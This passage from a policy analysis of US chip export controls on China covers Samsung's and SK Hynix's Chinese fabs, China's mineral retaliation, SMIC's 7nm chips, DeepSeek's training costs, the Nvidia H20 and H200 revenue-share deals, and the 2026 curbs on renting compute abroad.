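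BIS also applied a new foreign direct product rule to equipment made abroad, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. That was roughly the bargain Chorzempa and von Daniels had recommended to Europe. South Korea did not get an exemption.

In an interview published on 3 December 2026, Chorzempa said that scrutiny of Nvidia had made tighter restrictions more likely, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls*.

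### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea's two main memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had more to lose in China than most allied firms because they manufactured there. According to Chorzempa (2023), in *How US chip controls on China benefit and cost Korean firms*, they made around 40 per cent of their memory chips in China. He found that the controls did not restrict most of their chip sales to China. Korean chip exports fell by 14 per cent after October 2022, but memory prices were collapsing at the time, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed.

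Chorzempa thought the main danger was the factories' dependence on foreign equipment and servicing. He wrote that Washington was unlikely to cut off what they needed to keep running, but had signalled that it would not allow the technology to upgrade them. They would therefore become uncompetitive within a few years, and their owners would have to close or sell them and build new ones elsewhere, which would be very expensive even with subsidies. But the controls also helped the owners by holding back the Chinese companies that were trying to take their memory business. South Korea's finance ministry sponsored the study, according to Asia Business Daily's *US-China Tech Competition Battlefield*.

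The US government was at first more generous than Chorzempa had expected. In October 2023, three months after the brief, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) announced broader authorisations for the Korean plants as "validated end-users", a status that let suppliers ship approved equipment without a separate licence for each shipment.

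In August 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would remove Samsung and SK Hynix from the list and that it did not intend to license expansions, according to The Korea Times' *US to make it harder for SK hynix, Samsung to make chips* (2025). The department also ruled out upgrades, much as Chorzempa had forecast. An analyst quoted in The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips* warned that, without further steps against Chinese memory makers, the decision could help those makers take market share from the Korean firms. Four months later, Washington granted both companies a one-year licence, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

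Samsung and SK Hynix have nevertheless kept upgrading their factories in China. Kwon (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* that Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant, which makes about 40 per cent of the company's NAND, from chips of roughly 200 layers to 286. Samsung aims to process 5,000 silicon wafers a month at 286 layers by December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027. It says it is following US rules and not adding capacity. SK Hynix reportedly has approval to make chips of up to 240 layers in Dalian, up from 192. Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment for these upgrades Washington had approved.

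SK Hynix wants to expand its Dalian plant by filling empty factory space with American tools, and says the revenue would help pay for two NAND plants in New York state costing about $45 billion. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August without getting a licence for the expansion. They were also negotiating a separate licence for 2027 just to maintain the plant. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) uses the same dispute to argue that Washington cannot do without Korean companies.

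Chorzempa therefore predicted the policy well but has so far been too pessimistic about the factories. More than three years later, neither company has had to abandon its NAND plant, and both are producing well beyond the 128-layer threshold set in 2022. But they now depend on permission that expires every year, which is a poor basis for investing in a factory meant to run for decades.

The gain from weaker Chinese rivals has also shrunk in NAND. Kwon cites estimates that the Chinese company YMTC raised its share of China's market from 28 per cent in 2025 to 38.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung's share fell from 36 to 33.5 per cent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17. YMTC is already making small quantities of a 294-layer chip.

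### Micron's lost sales

In May 2023 China's internet regulator said that products from Micron, the American memory maker, had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. American politicians and companies pressed the Korean firms not to "backfill", or take over, Micron's lost sales, because that would let China punish an American company with little harm to itself.

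Chorzempa doubted that such a promise could work, according to Asia Business Daily. Memory chips are fairly interchangeable and often reach customers through distributors, so Samsung could not easily tell whether a new order replaced one from Micron. Demand was also about to recover, which would bring new orders anyway.

There was also no obvious level at which to cap sales. If a company sold 100 units in a boom year and 60 in a slump, sales of 80 would break a cap based on the slump but not one based on the boom. Competitors who agreed to preserve their market shares could face antitrust lawsuits, so Chorzempa thought governments would have to make any such agreement. Refusing orders from China during a slump would also be expensive for the memory makers, which, unlike ASML, did not have plenty of customers elsewhere to sell to instead.

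### China's retaliation

Chorzempa and von Daniels correctly wrote in March 2023 that China had "not substantially retaliated" against the export controls. They attributed its restraint partly to the strength of American technology and partly to Beijing's wish to look like the more reliable partner, since retaliation would drive away foreign investment and know-how. China opened its review of Micron a week after the paper came out.

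China then restricted mineral exports. In July 2023, a few days after the Dutch published their new equipment rules, it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. It announced controls on graphite, which is used in batteries, three days after the American rules of October 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after the next American package, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

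The timing strongly suggests retaliation in these cases. China began requiring licences for seven rare earth metals in April 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs, so that move is weaker evidence about export controls. In October 2025, after Washington extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed firms, Beijing announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence for certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended this rule and the December 2024 ban for about a year.

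Chorzempa and von Daniels had also warned that China might punish smaller countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they matched American controls, as it had punished Canada by detaining two Canadians after the arrest of a Huawei executive there. China's first mineral curbs applied to every country, but its December 2024 ban singled out the United States. China already produced almost all of the world's gallium in March 2023, so it had a chokepoint of its own even while it showed restraint.

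## Huawei, DeepSeek and Nvidia: have the controls worked?

China also responded to the controls by trying to make restricted chips itself. On 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Washington had tried to keep both companies from advancing beyond 10-nanometre chips. Searches found no dated comment by Chorzempa on the phone or on the later deals over Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips.

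### How SMIC made the chip

SMIC could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. It had older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometre light. In a single exposure, the best of these can print parallel lines about 80 nanometres apart, centre to centre, but the densest wiring on a 7 nanometre chip needs a spacing of about 40 nanometres.

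A factory can close that gap by printing the pattern in stages. It exposes and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres, then exposes and etches the lines in between. Another method builds thin walls on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two walls for each original line. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made its first 7 nanometre chips with DUV machines in 2018, so engineers knew it could be done.

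Every extra pass takes machine time and can introduce errors. If the second set of lines is a few nanometres out of place, neighbouring wires may touch. This reduces the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, especially for large chips. Suppose a process leaves 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random. About 82 per cent of one-square-centimetre chips, roughly the size of a phone processor, would have no defect (e^−0.2), compared with about 30 per cent of six-square-centimetre chips, closer to the size of a large AI chip (e^−1.2). SMIC's real defect rate is not public, but a factory that can supply phone processors may still struggle to make AI chips at a reasonable cost.

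A phone on sale therefore proved that SMIC could make working chips, but not how many or how cheaply. Raimondo told a House hearing that September that the government had no evidence of 7 nanometre production "at scale". CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* similarly argued that the controls had weaknesses but still limited what China could make in volume. State money also made it easier for SMIC to tolerate a poor yield. The company received 1.95 billion yuan in subsidies in 2022, according to The China Project's *Huawei's made-in-China smartphone has Washington scratching its head*.

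Critics of the controls could cite the phone's other components. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to see who made them, told The China Project that the share of Chinese components had risen by about half. Chinese companies now supplied radio parts that Huawei had once bought from the American firm Qorvo. Hutcheson thought the restrictions pushed Huawei to find workarounds and deprived American, European and Japanese suppliers of research money. Republicans in Congress drew the opposite conclusion and proposed cutting Huawei and SMIC off from the US financial system.

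War on the Rocks pointed out that SMIC's access to foreign DUV machines broke no US rule. But Fortune reported in March 2024 that American equipment also helped make the processor. Since 2020, factories anywhere had needed a licence to make chips for Huawei with American equipment, so SMIC could have obtained a machine legally and still broken the rules by using it to make the processor.

Huawei's next flagship phone, the Mate 70, supported the more cautious reading. Rumours had predicted a 5 nanometre chip, but TechInsights found another 7 nanometre one, which put Huawei about five years behind TSMC, according to Fortune (2024). The argument about volume now looks weaker. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, estimate that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies (the pieces of silicon at the core of chips) this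 year. They want Washington and its allies to restrict such machines by technical performance, refuse them to the whole of China by default and stop servicing those already there.

### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and came close to the best American systems. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors had read that DeepSeek had trained a model for $5.6 million.

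The number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the December 2024 model from which it built R1. The company reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or a little under two months of continuous use. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

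Nvidia had designed the H800 for China with a slower data link, like the A800, to stay within the 2022 limit. Washington banned it in October 2023. Chorzempa thought this history partly explained DeepSeek's success. In February 2025, in Newsio's *In fighting AI chip trade war with China, there's one big mistake*, he said the company had partly got around a limit that the US government later realised was "the wrong one". The government had meant to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips into something like a supercomputer, but DeepSeek seemed to have used clever software and hardware engineering to "neuter" the restriction. DeepSeek reported that it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication and scheduled work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit. Chorzempa added that technical experts had warned since at least early 2023 that an effective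 control would need other limits.

Some analysts saw DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the AI consulting firm Evident, told Newsio that the limits had forced DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, and that nobody could really "gatekeep" a field in which researchers share so much. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said controls were no substitute for building better models but saw no reason to give China an advantage. *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a letter in The Wall Street Journal, described the controls as a "speed bump" and noted that DeepSeek's founder had called them his company's biggest constraint.

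DeepSeek reported training on chips that Washington had at first allowed, so its success is better evidence about the 2022 limit than about controls in general. Extra chips are still valuable when methods are efficient, since a company with the same methods and ten times the chips can train larger models and run more experiments. The critics are right that a shortage encourages efficiency, and controls can't easily undo what engineers have learned. Allen (2025), testifying to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judged the controls against what might have happened if Washington had never blocked advanced AI chips. That is the right comparison, but it depends on estimates.

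### The AI diffusion rule

Chorzempa told Newsio that he feared a "knee-jerk response to ratchet up controls heavily" before the government had thought through the trade-offs. The new Trump administration was then reviewing the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule divided countries into three groups: eighteen close partners could buy AI chips fairly freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them, and most others faced caps on the computing power they could import. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

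Brookings, a Washington think tank, had called the rule an attempt at "a centrally planned global computing economy" that might push other countries towards Chinese technology. Newsio's article doesn't record whether Chorzempa thought the rule should be kept.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule that set worldwide caps. Fortune reported in June that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, welcomed the decision but was unhappy about the limits on trade with China. In April, the administration had stopped sales to China of the best chip Nvidia could still legally sell there.

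### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

Nvidia had built that chip, the H20, to fit the October 2023 limits. On the measure BIS uses, its processing power is 2,368 (148 × 16), less than half that of the A100. But it can read 4 terabytes a second from its memory, faster than the H100, which has much more processing power. Fast memory matters when a trained model answers questions, because the chip must reread much of the model for each new piece of text and may spend more time reading than calculating.

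In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it could no longer export the H20 to Chinese customers and expected a charge of $5.5 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. The charge came to $4.5 billion, according to Computer Weekly, and covered unsold stock and orders Nvidia had already placed with suppliers. The administration reversed course in July but held back the licences. On 6 August Huang and Trump agreed that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, according to the Tax Policy Center. Its competitor AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip.

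In the quarter that included the April halt, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion, according to Computer Weekly. Fifteen per cent of the combined $7.1 billion is about $1.1 billion, a rough indication of what the agreement might have brought in from a full quarter of sales. Nvidia owed nothing for that quarter because the agreement did not exist yet.

Whether Washington received any money is unclear. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment. Fortune reported that month that Nvidia had also left H20 sales to China out of its forecast because of "geopolitical issues". Colette Kress, its finance chief, said these sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if those issues eased. The government's share would then have been up to $750 million.

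Lawyers quickly found problems with the deal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a "user fee" on exported cargo that Congress itself had approved, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging fees for licence applications. But courts can rule on the deal only if somebody sues. Peter Harrell, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that he did not expect Nvidia or AMD to sue because they had "agreed" to pay. He thought other exporters eventually would if such fees became routine, and he warned that agencies might approve dangerous exports for the money.

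The security objection did not depend on the payment. Twenty former officials and experts had written to the Commerce Department calling the H20 a "potent accelerator" of China's most advanced AI, according to The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, said that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory speed. Liza Tobin, a China director on the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that companies could now pay to remove security restrictions.

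Trump and his allies replied that the government could reasonably share in American companies' success abroad, and that China's reliance on American technology would help American firms stay ahead. Taking a payment doesn't address the security objection, because the chips are just as useful to an army. The argument about reliance does address it, but holds only if Chinese companies buy the chips.

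### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, Fortune (2025) reported. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 was the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China, with nearly seven times the H20's processing power. This time the government would take 25 per cent.

The administration also changed how it would collect the money. In January 2026 it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026). PYMNTS reported that the licence terms capped volumes and required testing in the United States. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so the testing requirement brings them into the United States, where the government can charge an import tariff before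 they go on to China. This avoids an openly declared export tax, though a court could still consider whether the tariff amounts to one.

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing objected, and Nvidia had not sold them any by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings. The approvals had produced neither the expected revenue nor the reliance on American chips that the administration had used to justify the sales.

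### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips without importing any. A company in Shenzhen could rent computing time at a data centre in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and get back a trained model.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this practice. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a US licence to provide large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under US arms embargoes. The department also required licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to China. Beijing threatened countermeasures and accused Washington of "economic coercion", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks over new chip export curbs* (2026). Trump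 was due in Shenzhen the next day for a summit.

The rule came during a crisis at Nvidia over an alleged Chinese intelligence operation targeting Huang. He lost his post as chief executive but had regained it by late November, while congressional investigations continued, according to The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia, but China curbs, US scrutiny show no sign of easing* (2026). Investigators want to know how Nvidia's chips reached China and what the company knew about its dealings with MegaSpeed, a Singapore firm now on the Entity List. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, EconoTimes reported. Senators pressed him on how many chips China had obtained this way, among other questions, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

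According to EconoTimes' summary of the interview published that day, Chorzempa said that both the White House and Congress had become more likely to tighten the restrictions. The Commerce Department was also under pressure over its enforcement. He said the department had closed a loophole that let Chinese firms rent chips in Malaysia owned by non-Chinese companies, which removed an option for firms relying on Nvidia. He expected the shift could hurt China's AI capabilities in the short term. According to EconoTimes, it remains unclear how much it will help China's own chip industry.

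Reuters (2026) reported on 2 December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are moving money budgeted for Nvidia chips to Chinese chips. Orders from such large customers give Chinese chipmakers revenue and experience, but don't by themselves increase the number of chips SMIC can make.

Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, prefers targeted enforcement to sweeping new limits, warning that such limits would weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue, by contrast, that Washington can't hope to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China. The two positions are closer on smuggling, which is already illegal, than on renting, which was legal until November. Enforcement is a problem for both positions. Emily Kilcrease of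 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the Commerce Department had lost technical expertise, according to EconoTimes. The department now has to police data centres around the world.

How much a short-term setback matters depends partly on how quickly AI advances. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, at the centre of the debate over controls. If an early lead in computing power lets a country improve its AI faster, a delay of a year or two could have lasting effects. If progress is slower or methods spread quickly, China has more time to catch up using its own chips. Rhodium expects Washington to settle between making deals with Beijing and strictly enforcing the controls.

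### Can Huawei catch Nvidia?

Supporters of the controls disagree about how well China can replace the chips it cannot buy. After the H200 announcement, McGuire argued that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Fedasiuk and Torres expect Huawei to make enough cutting-edge chips to challenge American leadership in AI, unless Washington and its allies limit China's purchases and upgrades of older lithography machines.

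Making large numbers of chips would not be enough for Huawei to catch up, because total computing power also depends on how powerful each chip is. The limits on chipmaking equipment probably explain part of Huawei's difficulty. Beijing also contributed to China's shortage of computing power by turning away H200s that Washington was willing to sell.
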